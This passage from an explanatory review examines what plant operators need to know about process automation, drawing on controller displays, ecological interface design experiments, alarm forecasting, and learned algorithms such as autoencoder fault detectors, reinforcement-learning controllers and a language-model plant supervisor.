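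Earlier experiments with similar tasks were less encouraging. The extra information made people more inclined to agree with the program, and most of the gain came from accepting good advice rather than rejecting bad advice. In one experiment (Bhaskara et al., 2021), people with more information rejected bad advice less often. This matters in a plant because the operator is there largely to step in when the automation is wrong.

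Letting people choose how much information they see does not seem to solve the problem. When participants in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) had this choice, they used the automation no more accurately than with a fixed setting.

It is also unclear how far student experiments apply to control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, examined related research on how performance changes as machines take over more of a task. Only four of the 18 studies in a leading meta-analysis had participants who were not students, and those four gave little support to the overall pattern. The evidence on transparency is more encouraging. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites studies of experts in realistic tasks, including ship navigation and supervising automated driving,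 that generally found a benefit.

### When one controller manages thirty variables

Transparency is harder to achieve with a model-based predictive controller, a type of multivariable controller common in refineries. It uses a model fitted to plant data to predict how changing one variable will affect the others. *The MPC Elucidator* (Guerlain et al., 2002), reprinted in Johnsen's collection, describes a medium-sized controller that keeps 20 to 30 quantities within limits by adjusting six to eight others, usually valves. It also allows for two or three disturbances that it can measure but not control, such as air temperature. Operators set the upper and lower limits, and the controller chooses the targets.

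Guerlain and colleagues interviewed seven control engineers and observed and interviewed ten operators. They found that operators had difficulty monitoring, diagnosing and adjusting these controllers, partly because the displays scattered the information they needed over many pages of numbers. An operator had to open at least 40 screens to find out what a controller with 36 variables was set to maximize or minimize, and had to know that a negative coefficient meant "maximize" and a positive one meant "minimize". The displays lacked other information altogether, such as a summary of how the controller had behaved over time.

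The controller's behaviour was most confusing when too many variables had reached their limits. It might then do something drastic, such as cutting production, to keep the rest within bounds. An operator who sees production fall might suspect a fault in the plant, when in fact the controller is keeping the plant within limits that the operator set earlier. To recognise this, the operator needs to know which variables have reached their limits and what the controller will give up to stay within them, and knowing the mathematics of its optimization would not help.

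Guerlain and colleagues designed a new display that shows these relationships graphically and groups related information. Their paper is a design case study, so it is better evidence of what operators lacked than of how much the display helps.

### A practitioner's case for understanding control loops

Norman Lieberman, a chemical engineer with more than fifty years in the industry, argues that every unit operator should understand control loops, and supports this with refinery cases in *Beyond back-to-basics*.

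In April 1975, Lieberman was supervising a unit in Texas City when he noticed that a gauge on a tower read 450 psi (31 bar). The tower normally ran at 290 psi, and its relief valve should have opened at 320. An anti-corrosion chemical had plugged both the relief valve and the tap, the small opening through which the control system sensed the pressure. The controller regulated the pressure by adding steam, so a false low reading could make it heat a tower that was already over its limit. The high-pressure alarm used the same tap and did not sound. Lieberman switched the steam to manual, guided by the local gauge, and moved the alarm to a different tap.

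Another example is a gauge that infers a liquid level from the pressure difference between two taps. Once the liquid covers the upper tap, the reading sticks at, say, 90 per cent, however high the liquid rises. A perfectly straight line on the trend graph suggests this fault. Lieberman associates it with the 2005 Texas City explosion, although the CSB found that the gauge there worked by buoyancy.

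Lieberman concludes from such cases that operators should switch to manual control when an instrument or control loop contradicts what people observe in the plant. This stops a controller from acting on a false reading, but a person can also act on one. During a start-up in 1980, a young engineer warned Lieberman that parts inside a sulphur plant's reactor were glowing yellow, which meant they were close to 3,000 °F (1,650 °C). Lieberman trusted a thermometer that read 1,800 °F and told her to turn up the gas, but workers had inserted the thermometer only halfway through the brick lining. The parts melted, and the plant was shut down for two weeks.

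Lieberman had designed that plant and already knew the theory. It would have helped to know where the sensor was and to take the colour of the glowing parts seriously. Switching to manual also has risks. In the cabin air experiments, some participants took over more controllers than they could handle. Lieberman's cases are one engineer's recollections, and they leave out any occasions when the automatic controller was right and the person who overrode it was wrong.

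### What to know about a conventional controller

O'Hara and colleagues recommend that displays keep operators aware of the automation's goals, status, progress and difficulties, and help them tell whether a failure lies in the automation or in the plant. Combined with the cases above, this suggests six things that an operator should know about any controller they supervise:

| Item | Example tank | Why it matters |
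|---|---|---|
| Mode | Automatic or manual | In manual, the controller does not correct the level |
| Target | 2.0 m | A colleague's new setpoint can look like a fault |
| Inputs | One level sensor, which the alarm also uses | If the sensor is wrong, the alarm is no check on it |
| Current action | Commanding the outlet valve to 45 per cent | The usual position is 50 per cent, so something has changed |
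| Limits | The outlet passes at most 40 t/h, and closing it can't stop a leak | The operator can tell when the controller will need help |
| Response to a bad signal | Depends on how engineers configured it | The valve may freeze or move when the signal fails |

The last item covers two situations. If the signal disappears or goes outside the possible range, engineers can program the controller to hold the valve still, move it to a preset position or switch to manual. If the signal is wrong but plausible, as with a plugged tap, the controller carries on as usual. An operator who has learned only about the first situation might assume that a controller still in automatic must have a good signal.

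Mode, target and current action change from minute to minute, so they belong on the screen, beside the equipment they affect. The other three items on the list rarely change, so operators can learn them in training and look them up when needed. For a predictive controller, the screen should also show which limits are active. The list omits the three-term formula because none of these cases depended on operators knowing it. The list is inferred from guidance and cases, and the experiments did not test it as a whole.

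### When automation can stay in the background

Some automation works best when nobody has to think about it. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which silently compensates when a car loses grip during braking or steering and saves thousands of lives a year. They see little reason to show drivers how it works, and a driver in a skid has no time to read an explanation.

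MCAS was also quick, silent and usually correct, but when it failed, the pilots had to recognise what it was doing and counter it quickly. Designers of plant automation can ask what operators would have to do if each device failed. If the operator would have to take over from a failed level controller, its mode, inputs and current action need to be easy to see. If a protection system shuts down a pump and leaves the plant in a safe state, the operator does not need to follow its logic while it works, but does need to know that it has acted, because otherwise the stopped pump looks like a new fault.

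Whether it helps operators to see what the automation is doing depends on how the device actually fails, and designers can be wrong about that, as Boeing was. Skraaning and colleagues therefore want designers to compare visible and hidden automation in realistic situations, with people at the controls.

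## Can a display supply process knowledge that operators would otherwise have to remember?

Designers can use the screen to explain the process as well as the automation. The operator at Texas City had no display of the tower's mass balance. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, explain how a designer could draw one. Their method, ecological interface design, starts from the physical constraints that a plant obeys when it is working normally and shows each one graphically, so that operators can see a violation instead of calculating it.

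Displays of this kind can spare operators some of the remembering and arithmetic. They improved diagnosis in several experiments and helped licensed nuclear crews in the early minutes of events that no procedure covered. However, the benefit was clearest for people who already knew some physics, and the displays can mislead when the plant lacks the right sensors.

### Describing a heated tank at five levels

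Conventional control rooms have roughly one indicator for each sensor. Vicente and Rasmussen compare this to tying your shoes with two robotic arms while reading the positions of the arms, the laces and the shoe from 15 dials. The data are available, but the person has to put them together.

Their own example is a simulated process called DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), in which two pumps and six valves supply two heated tanks. The operator has to keep one tank at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while meeting the demand for water from each.

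For simplicity, take only the 40 °C tank, with invented numbers. It holds 10 tonnes of water. Every hour 6 tonnes flow in at 10 °C and 6 tonnes flow out at 40 °C, and a heater warms the water. To decide what belongs on the screen, the designer describes the tank at five levels, known as an abstraction hierarchy:

| Level | The heated tank | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Supply 6 t/h of water at 40 °C | Targets on the outflow and temperature scales |
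| Abstract function | Conservation of mass and energy | A balance graphic for water and one for heat |
| Generalized function | Supplying, heating, storing and removing water | Bars for the flows and the heating rate |
| Physical function | The pump, valve and heater, with their settings | Pointers for the settings, and an on/off label |
| Physical form | Where the parts are and how pipes connect them | The layout of the diagram |

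Each level explains why the one below it is there and how the one above it is achieved. The heater supplies heat, the heat keeps the energy in balance, and that balance keeps the water at 40 °C. If the temperature drifts, an operator can start at the top and work down, first checking whether the amount of water is changing or only the heat. If it is only the heat, the operator checks whether the heat input or output has changed, and if it is the input, whether the feed or the heater accounts for it. The operator then inspects one or two pieces of equipment instead of all of them.

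The links between levels also show side effects. The feed valve supplies cold water, so opening it changes both the water level and the temperature, whereas the heater changes only the temperature. It is therefore easier to settle the water level first and then the temperature. Most participants in a study by Moray and colleagues worked this out after 12 attempts at controlling a similar system. Vicente and Rasmussen expected people to notice it sooner if the screen showed why.

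An ordinary piping diagram of DURESS shows the purpose, the equipment and its layout. It leaves out the two levels that connect the equipment to the purpose, so the operator has to remember them.

### What the balance graphics show when something breaks

The graphic for water resembles a funnel. A bar across the top shows the inflow, a bar across the bottom shows the outflow, and a scale at the side shows how much water the tank holds. A line joins the ends of the two bars. When the flows are equal, the line is vertical and the level should stay constant. When the bottom bar is longer, the line slants and the level should fall. The more the line slants, the faster the level should fall.

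The graphic for heat works the same way, except that its top bar has two parts, one for the heat in the feed and one for the heat from the heater. A third graphic between the two shows the temperature, which is the stored heat divided by the amount of water. It has a diagonal line that tilts as the amount of water changes. A second line runs across from the stored heat to the diagonal, where it turns and continues to the temperature scale.

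The next table gives heat in tonne-degrees to keep the arithmetic simple. One tonne-degree is the heat that warms a tonne of water by 1 °C, and the heat in the water is counted from 0 °C. In the healthy tank, the feed brings in 60 tonne-degrees an hour, the heater adds 180 and the outflow removes 240.

| State of the tank | Water in (t/h) | Water out (t/h) | Level | Heat in | Heat out | Temperature |
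|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 6 | 6 | Steady | 240 | 240 | Steady |
| Feed valve blocked | 0 | 6 | Falls by 6 t/h | 180 | 240 | Rises, at first by 18 °C an hour |
| Heater gives two-thirds of its usual heat | 6 | 6 | Steady | 180 | 240 | Falls, at first by 6 °C an hour |
| Leak of 1 t/h, no automatic control | 6 | 6 | Falls by 1 t/h | 240 | 240 | Steady |
| Leak of 1 t/h, automatic control of level and temperature | 7 | 6 | Steady | 280 | 240 | Steady |

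A blocked valve makes the water graphic slant sharply. The valve's pointer still shows it open, but the flow bar beside it shows zero, so the operator can find the fault by comparing the two. Vicente and Rasmussen also use a blocked valve as their simplest case.

The weak heater and the blocked valve produce the same two heat bars, but the temperature falls with the weak heater and rises with the blocked valve. With the valve blocked, the tank initially loses 15 per cent of its heat an hour but 60 per cent of its water, so the remaining water gets hotter. Few operators would want to divide heat by water in their heads during an upset. On the screen, the diagonal line tilts when the valve is blocked and stays still when the heater is weak.

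A leak appears as a mismatch between the line and the level. Without automatic control, the level sinks even though the inflow and outflow bars are equal and the line is vertical. With automatic control, the level and temperature both look normal, as in the leaking tank described earlier, but the line slants to show that the level should be rising. An operator no longer has to remember the mass balance formula but still has to know that the line and the level should agree.

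The operator also has to watch long enough to notice the change, because at 1 t/h the leak takes six minutes to lower the level by 1 per cent. Designers could have the software calculate the missing flow and display it, so that the operator would not have to watch for it. That calculation would be a small diagnostic algorithm, and the operator would need to know how its assumptions could fail.

### Students and DURESS

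Vicente (1992), in *Memory recall in a process control system*, tested such a display on 24 graduate students. Twelve studied mechanical or nuclear engineering, and the other twelve had never taken a science or engineering degree. On a 20-question test about heat and flow, the engineers averaged 14.7 and the others averaged 9.6. The engineers knew the theory but were not experienced at controlling the system.

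Participants watched clips lasting 25 to 30 seconds, without being able to intervene, then estimated the final value of every variable and answered questions about what had happened. Half of the clips combined readings from different events, which made them physically impossible. The rest showed a steady plant, an ordinary change in volume, a leak, a blocked valve or a change in the incoming water temperature. Everyone used two displays. One showed 16 variables, mostly equipment settings, and the other added 18 more, including the flows and the balance graphics.

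Overall, people diagnosed more clips correctly with the fuller display. Counting person by person, the advantage was clear only among the engineers. The table shows how many participants were better at identifying the exact type of event with each display:

| | Better with the balance graphics | Better without them | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-scientists | 7 | 4 | 1 |

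This suggests that people need some process knowledge to use what the screen shows about the process. The evidence is inconclusive, because a standard analysis of the average scores found no significant difference between the two groups' gains. Vicente gives more weight to the person-by-person results because the non-scientists' scores varied so much.

People remembered the equipment settings less accurately with the fuller display, however, probably because they had twice as many variables to watch. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* also reviews usability concerns that arose in later designers' own projects.

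A bigger problem in interpreting the experiment is that the two displays did not show the same measurements. An operator can recognise a blocked valve by seeing that it is open but has no flow through it, and the simpler display did not show the flow. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra readings rather than from the way the designer drew them. *Benefits of Ecological Interfaces Under Equivalent Sensor Sets* (Jamieson, Ma and St-Cyr, 2020) addresses this problem by comparing interfaces that draw on equivalent sensors.

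Watching short clips is also very different from running a plant. In *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1995) had people control an interactive version, DURESS II, over six months. They compared an ecological display with a traditional piping and instrumentation diagram. Participants started up, adjusted and shut down the process, and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. Six months gives people time to develop diagnostic rules, so this design is a fairer test of whether a display remains useful to someone who knows the plant well.

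An ecological display may also help during normal operation. Carrasco, Jamieson and St-Cyr (2014) re-examined earlier data in *Revisiting three ecological interface design experiments to investigate performance and control stability* and concluded that people with the ecological display performed better under normal conditions, where previous reports had found no difference in task performance. Overlapping groups of researchers did all of this work, using versions of one small simulated process.

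### Licensed crews and events without a procedure

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested the approach with six licensed crews from a nuclear plant. The simulator imitated their type of plant, a 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor. Only the turbine side had ecological displays, so the results concern the turbine operators.

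The experiment compared three types of display: a computer version of the plant's original wall panels, an improved version with small trend graphs and some graphics that combined several readings, and an ecological display. All three used the same alarm displays. Each crew trained for about seven hours and then worked through six scenarios, one anticipated and one unanticipated event with each type of display. Plant procedures could resolve the anticipated events but not the unanticipated ones.

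A process expert watched the crews and gave them zero to three points for each item on a list of desirable actions. The researchers scored the first five to ten minutes, before any alarm, separately from the 30 to 40 minutes that followed. They adjusted the scores for how difficult the operators had found the work.

The ecological displays gave a marked advantage only for unanticipated events before the first alarm. The type of display made little difference for anticipated events, or for either kind of event after the first alarm.

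This partly supports the theory behind the design, which predicted that the displays would help most with unfamiliar events. The theory also predicted better performance after the alarm, when crews were solving the problem, but Lau and colleagues did not find this. Perhaps the alarms showed every crew where to look, so the process displays mattered less from then on.

For each type of display, the result depends on only six runs with unanticipated events, one per crew. The expert who scored the crews watched them work and could presumably see which display they had. Burns and colleagues published results on situation awareness from the same experiment, so their paper is not an independent replication.

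The closest evidence comes from Jamieson, who tested an ecological display with professional operators in a full-scope petrochemical simulator. Lau and colleagues report that his results agreed with many of the laboratory findings. Two studies of simulated power plants used university students, and one of these examined how to combine displays and move between them, rather than whether ecological displays outperform conventional ones.

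Vicente and Rasmussen also cite a display of a power plant's heat cycle that operators at a working nuclear plant liked. The operators' approval is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the display improves performance. The nuclear crews in the transparency experiments also generally liked the start-up displays, but they detected fewer deviations with them.

### Learning the process or leaning on the picture

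A good display might teach operators the process well enough that they could later manage without it, or it might leave them so little to work out that they never learn it. Vicente and Rasmussen hoped for the first. They wrote that operators should gradually learn the constraints by using the display, but that those in real plants would also need instruction, above all for faults they had never experienced.

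In *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, Borst, Visser and colleagues describe an ecological display as an "externalized mental model" and ask whether it also shapes the model inside a person's head. They write that six-month process control studies reported gains in students' skill and knowledge but had several limitations. In *A longitudinal study of the effects of ecological interface design on deep knowledge*, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1998) looked specifically at participants' understanding of the system.

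Borst and colleagues trained 16 novices to detect and resolve conflicts between aircraft in a simplified air traffic task. One group learned with an ecological display and the other from instruction. In the final sessions, both groups used a conventional radar display. Their overall performance did not differ significantly, so training with the ecological display did not clearly leave people dependent on it. With only 16 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference in either direction.

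The group that had used the ecological display reasoned more laboriously about the situation and its goals. According to *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control*, an earlier account of the experiment, they reflected more critically and acted later, which occasionally helped them solve new kinds of conflict. Such a delay is acceptable when a plant operator is dealing with a slow leak, but not when a tower is about to overflow.

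### When the plant lacks the sensors

The two controllers on the heated tank need only a level sensor and a thermometer. The balance graphics also need flow meters on the feed and outlet, and measurements of the incoming water's temperature and the heat that the heater actually delivers. Many plants do not measure all of these, and adding sensors costs money.

Designers can calculate a missing value from the others, but this can hide faults that the graphic should reveal. Suppose the tank has no feed meter, so the software calculates the inflow from the outflow and the change in level. When the tank leaks at 1 t/h without automatic control, the outflow is 6 t/h and the level is falling by 1 t/h, which gives a calculated inflow of 5 t/h. These values are consistent with each other because the inflow was calculated as if there were no leak. The graphic therefore cannot reveal the leak, and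 an operator would look for a problem in the feed.

Reising (1999), in *The Impact of Instrumentation Location and Reliability on the Performance of Operators*, tested this objection with a simulated pasteurization plant. The ecological display appeared to support diagnosis when dedicated sensors supplied the values it needed, but diagnosis was worse when the software derived those values from sensors elsewhere in the plant. Compared with a conventional diagram that showed the measured data as numbers, the ecological display with derived values helped people detect faults and reason about them in general terms, but their diagnoses were less accurate. Averaged over all conditions, neither display was better.

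Reising found that whether information on a display helps operators can depend on its source. This is a reason for designers to test what a display shows as well as how it shows it, using the sensors that the plant really has. Vicente and Rasmussen, by contrast, argued that analysis alone can settle what information belongs on the screen, and that experiments need only determine how to draw it.

If the healthy tank's outlet meter develops a fault and starts to read 1 t/h low, the graphic slants just as it does when a controller compensates for a leak. So the operator still needs a separate check to tell a faulty meter from a leak.

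Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged part of this. Anyone who sees a plant through an instrument has to "trust the designer" to have chosen the right properties, and a fault may make another property relevant. In their shoelace example, the dials would not show the tension in a lace, which a person would need to know if it snapped. They answer that mass and energy are conserved in every fault, so the balances are always a sound basis for control. The water in the tank does obey these laws in every fault, but the readings on the screen do not always balance.

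Noisy or failed sensors do not seem to make ecological displays worse for controlling a process. In *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013) gradually increased the noise in some of the sensors of DURESS III. People with the ecological display reached their targets faster than people with the other display at every level of noise. Reising likewise found that sensor failures did not harm steady control with either display. Diagnosis is more vulnerable than control, particularly when a calculated value on the screen looks like a measurement. Marking calculated values on the graphic would at least show operators which ones depend on assumptions.

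### Forecasts of alarms

A display can also help by giving operators information sooner. In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues tested Early Warning, software that predicts when an alarm will sound. It does not show any physical relations.

Sixty-one chemical engineering students monitored a simulated depropanizer, a distillation column that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. It had 23 measured variables, eight of which had alarms. In each task, a fault such as a failing pump or a dirty condenser set off a series of alarms, and the student chose the cause from a list. Every student did two scored tasks with forecasts and two without. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer from the right area of the plant earned half a point.

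| | With forecasts | Without forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to diagnosis | 124 s | 144 s |
| Median time to diagnosis | 101 s | 126 s |
| Average accuracy, all students | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Average accuracy, highest-scoring third | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Average accuracy, lowest-scoring third | 0.29 | 0.46 |

The forecasts arrived an average of 28 seconds before the alarms, and students reached a diagnosis about 20 seconds earlier. Accuracy did not improve, and the small drop among all students could easily be due to chance. Adhitya and colleagues explain that the forecasts gave students the same information earlier, so they went through the same reasoning and came to the same conclusions.

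Earlier alarms are not enough to identify some of the faults. Losing the hot oil that heats the column sets off the same sequence of alarms as a dirty reboiler (the heat exchanger that the oil flows through). To tell the two faults apart, a student had to check the oil flow, which drops to zero only when the oil is lost. A forecast of the next alarm does not provide the process knowledge needed to make that check.

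The weaker students may even have lost accuracy. With forecasts, they opened an average of 3.8 trend graphs or other items per task, compared with 5.75 without them. A larger share of these items were relevant, but the students may have settled on an answer before checking enough. The researchers grouped the students afterwards by the same scores they then compared, so this result needs confirmation. More than 77 per cent of the students said the forecasts were helpful.

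Early Warning forecasts seem to help people reach the same diagnosis faster, while the balance graphic in an ecological display can give them a reason to reach a different one. An operator whose diagnostic rules are sound might benefit more from the forecast, especially when time is short.

### Process and automation on the same screen

A balance graphic shows what is happening to the water but not what the controller is set to achieve. The next table compares four faults in the heated tank. In the last two, the demand for water has risen from 6 to 7 t/h.

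| Fault | What a process display shows | What an automation display shows |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 7 in, 6 out, level steady | Command to open the feed valve further than usual |
| Feed valve partly blocked | 6 in, 6 out, level steady | Command to open the feed valve further than usual |
| Level controller frozen | 6 in, 7 out, level falling | Command unchanged |
| Feed valve jammed | 6 in, 7 out, level falling | Command to open the feed valve further than usual |

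An operator who sees only the process display cannot tell a frozen controller from a jammed valve, and one who sees only the automation display cannot tell a leak, a partial blockage and a jammed valve apart. With both displays, the operator can distinguish all four faults, which is the practical reason for putting the controller's command beside the flow and the level. A designer applying Jamieson and Vicente's 2005 control-theory analysis would also show the command, the valve's real position and the resulting flow separately, so that operators don't mistake one for another.

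Most of the experiments that combine the two kinds of information come from aviation. In *Supporting fault diagnosis of automated advice in a supervisory air traffic control task* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017), 16 participants supervised automation that proposed ways to keep aircraft apart, sometimes based on faulty data. Participants had a radar display and an ecological display of the available solutions. Adding explicit links between the two displays helped them detect and diagnose the faults when traffic was complex, but it also led them to take over from the automation whether or not anything was wrong. The system group in the cabin air experiments had the same tendency.

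*Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* describes an ecological display for rerouting aircraft that also shows the limits guiding a path-planning algorithm. The designers made two versions for an experiment with ten participants. One started from the system's goal and added the physical implications, and the other did the reverse. For the heated tank, the equivalent would be a balance graphic marked with the controller's limits, such as the largest flow it may command.

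As automation takes over more of a task, designers have to decide how much of the process to keep on the screen. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) says that additional layers of automation make the functions they control less relevant to the operator's display. The operator can then concentrate on longer-term matters, such as managing resources. This advice suits aircraft better than process plants. The paper notes that pilots do little diagnosis during a flight, because they reconfigure the aircraft, find somewhere to land and leave the rest to mechanics. A plant operator often has to find the fault while the process is running, and the fault may be in the very function that a controller has taken over, as with the leaking tank.

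In newer work, Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli used machine learning to build a decision aid for resolving aircraft conflicts and tested it with 34 air traffic controllers. They varied how transparent the advice was and how closely it matched each controller's own way of working. The match affected the controllers' performance and their willingness to accept the advice. People may therefore accept a suggestion because it resembles what they would have done, even when that would have been wrong.

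These experiments do not compare a display of the process with a display of the algorithm on the same faults, so they cannot show which is the better use of limited screen space. One advantage of a process display is that operators can use it to check an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm is too complicated to explain. Suppose the algorithm advises cutting the heater on the healthy tank from 180 to 120 tonne-degrees an hour. The operator can see from the heat graphic that a total of only 180 would then enter while 240 leaves, so the water would cool, and can question the advice. This check fails if the algorithm and the graphic use the same faulty sensor, because both would be wrong in the same way.

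## What can an operator know about an algorithm learned from data?

The balance graphic on the heated tank lets an operator question an algorithm's advice without knowing how the algorithm produced it. This matters more when the algorithm is learned from data. The tank's level controller has two constants, and anyone who knows them can work out why a leak moved the valve by five points. A learned algorithm has thousands or even billions of such numbers, called parameters. Training sets them, and no engineer chose any of them for a reason an operator could look up.

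Operators can find out which readings an algorithm learned from data uses, what conditions its training covered and how often it is wrong. But often nobody can tell them why it gave a particular output, so they have to judge that output by what they know about the plant.

### A detector that flags unfamiliar readings

One common fault detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the readings from them. Engineers train it on data from normal running. It can rebuild the readings well only by using relations between them, for example that outflow follows inflow. When a fault breaks a relation, the rebuilt readings no longer match the real ones. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, measure the mismatch with this reconstruction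 error:

s = (1/N) · Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

N is the number of readings, xᵢ is a real reading and x̂ᵢ is its rebuilt value. Each reading is scaled so that 0 is its normal average and one unit is its normal variation (one standard deviation).

Suppose that the example tank's feed normally varies by about 1 t/h around 20 t/h, and that the outflow and valve follow it. A simple network might learn that these three readings move together, and rebuild each of them as the average of the three. The 2 t/h leak then gives the following result:

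| Reading | Real value | Scaled | Rebuilt | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2.0 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inflow | 20 t/h | 0 | −1.33 | 1.78 |
| Outflow | 18 t/h | −2 | −1.33 | 0.44 |
| Valve opening | 45% | −2 | −1.33 | 0.44 |

The average squared error is 0.67. If the feed had really dropped to 18 t/h, all three scaled values would be −2, the network would rebuild them exactly, and the error would be zero.

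Engineers then choose a threshold. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) uses the average error on the training data plus a multiple, such as 2.5, of its standard deviation. If healthy errors average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.06, the threshold is 0.20 and the leak sets off an alarm. A leak of 1 t/h produces an error of only 0.17, so it does not set off the alarm. Lowering the multiple to 1.5 would catch this leak but also cause more false alarms.

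A high score means that the readings are unfamiliar, which can happen without a fault. Suppose managers cut the feed to 15 t/h, far below anything in the training data, and the network rebuilds the three scaled values as −3 instead of −5. The healthy tank then scores 3, more than four times the leak's score. Ammar Khodja and colleagues warn that a single model of normal running can cause false alarms when conditions change and still miss moderate faults. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) therefore sets a separate threshold for each product grade. Small faults can be hard to detect even with a good threshold. In *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring* (2026), an autoencoder's error rose clearly in major events but barely responded to minor instabilities.

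Researchers often test detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor that recycles gas, and a stripper that removes leftover reactants from the product. The usual data set has 41 measurements, 11 valve positions or flow settings, and 20 faults.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues trained their detector on 400 fault-free runs of this plant. They measured how reliably it gave faulty periods higher scores than healthy ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The detector averaged 0.77 over the 20 faults. It reached 0.92 for a sticking valve on the reactor's cooling water, but only 0.52 for a sudden, lasting change in that water's temperature.

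One possible reason is that the detector subtracts from each reading its average over the past two and a half hours, which makes it hard to detect a change that has already settled. If so, the detector would probably miss the leak in the example tank once the controller had steadied the level. An operator can use this information without understanding neural networks.

### A controller trained by trial and error

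In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a plant by trial and error. Engineers usually start in a simulator, because the program controls the plant badly at first. On the example tank, the program would read the level and flows and move the valve, and the simulator would calculate what happened next. The program would receive a score, called a reward, for the result. Over many rounds, training adjusts the parameters so the program favours moves that lead to a higher total reward.

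Engineers write the reward, so operators can know what it contains. Suppose that at each step the program loses 100 times the square of the level deviation in metres, plus 0.1 times the square of the valve movement in percentage points. It then loses 1 for a level 10 cm off target, 0.04 for a level 2 cm off, and 0.4 for moving the valve by two percentage points. An operator can predict from this that the controller will tolerate small deviations for a while to avoid moving the valve.

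Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the supplier Yokogawa, describes a case at ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level in a distillation column steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained a reinforcement learning program on it. They reviewed the program's behaviour and retrained it if that behaviour was hard to explain. Operators then spent six months reviewing the program's recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted.

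The program learns only about situations that the simulator can imitate. If the simulated tank never leaks, training doesn't show how the controller will respond to a leak. Even ordinary conditions can differ from the simulation. In *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026) describe heating and lighting controllers that looked promising in simulation. The gap between simulation and reality was larger than expected in a university building with irregular occupancy and incomplete sensor coverage.

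### A language model that proposes actions

A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions. To use one as a supervisor, engineers turn the plant's readings into text and ask the model to choose from a list of permitted actions. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, built such a system for a simulated acetone plant. It works in six steps:

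1. A statistical monitor compares 42 readings and controller outputs with normal data. It uses two measures, one of them a reconstruction error, and reports a fault when either stays above its limit for three samples in a row.
2. A program or a language model ranks possible faults from a catalogue, using the unusual readings, alarms, failed pumps and controllers at the end of their range.
3. Software looks up the related equipment, limits and possible actions in a database about the plant.
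4. A planning step summarizes the suspected fault and the options.
5. The language model proposes up to three commands, such as starting a spare pump or cutting production, and writes a justification.
6. Software rejects impossible commands. Depending on the version, a second check then decides whether to carry out the rest.

The model cannot bypass the plant's safety interlocks. Without the system, 18 of 20 fault scenarios stopped the simulated plant. With three of the four language models and a second check, 5 to 8 did. With the fourth, a small model called Llama 3.2 3B, the plant stopped 13 times with no second check, 7 times when fixed rules checked the model's proposals, and 15 times when another call to the same model checked them. The simulation paused while the models were deciding, so these results do not show whether the models would be fast enough in a real upset.

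The model's justification is more text from the same network, and it may not describe how the network arrived at the command. The versions with fixed rules don't rely on the model's statements about the diagnosis and instead check the plant's own records for evidence.

### What operators can know, and what developers may not

The five facts in the next table are available for all three kinds of algorithm, at least in principle:

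| Fact | Detector | Trained controller | Language-model supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Which sensors, and how many hours of readings | Which sensors, and which valves it can move | What the text summary of the plant includes |
| Training range | Products, feed rates and seasons in the data | Conditions the simulator could imitate | Mostly general text, so the faults used to test it are a better guide |
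| Error rates | Missed faults and false alarms, for each type of fault | How often operators had to take over | Wrong diagnoses and needless actions |
| Behaviour outside that range | May flag a healthy plant or miss a fault | May make unsuitable moves within its fixed limits | May give a plausible but wrong diagnosis |
| Last update | Date of the training data | Date of the controller and its simulator | Version of the model and of its instructions |

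Someone has to measure these things and tell the operators. Behaviour outside the training range is the hardest to determine, because engineers can test only the situations they think of, so it helps operators to know what will still protect the plant if the algorithm goes wrong. At ENEOS, fixed rules limit what the learned controller can do, the ordinary alarms and interlocks stay on, and operators can switch the controller off.

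Developers can repeat every calculation that led to a particular output, but a list of a million multiplications doesn't give a person a usable reason for it. Using an algorithm's internal weights as an explanation can mislead, as the detector built by Ammar Khodja and colleagues shows. For each sensor, the detector calculates how much weight to give to every other sensor, and researchers often assume that such weights reflect how the plant is connected. The team checked them against 22 pairs of variables linked by control loops, pipes or physical laws. At most two of the detector's 30 strongest links were among these pairs, while simple correlations between the readings found six. The detector could recognise many faults without having learned a usable map of the plant's connections.

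### When the plant changes and the algorithm does not

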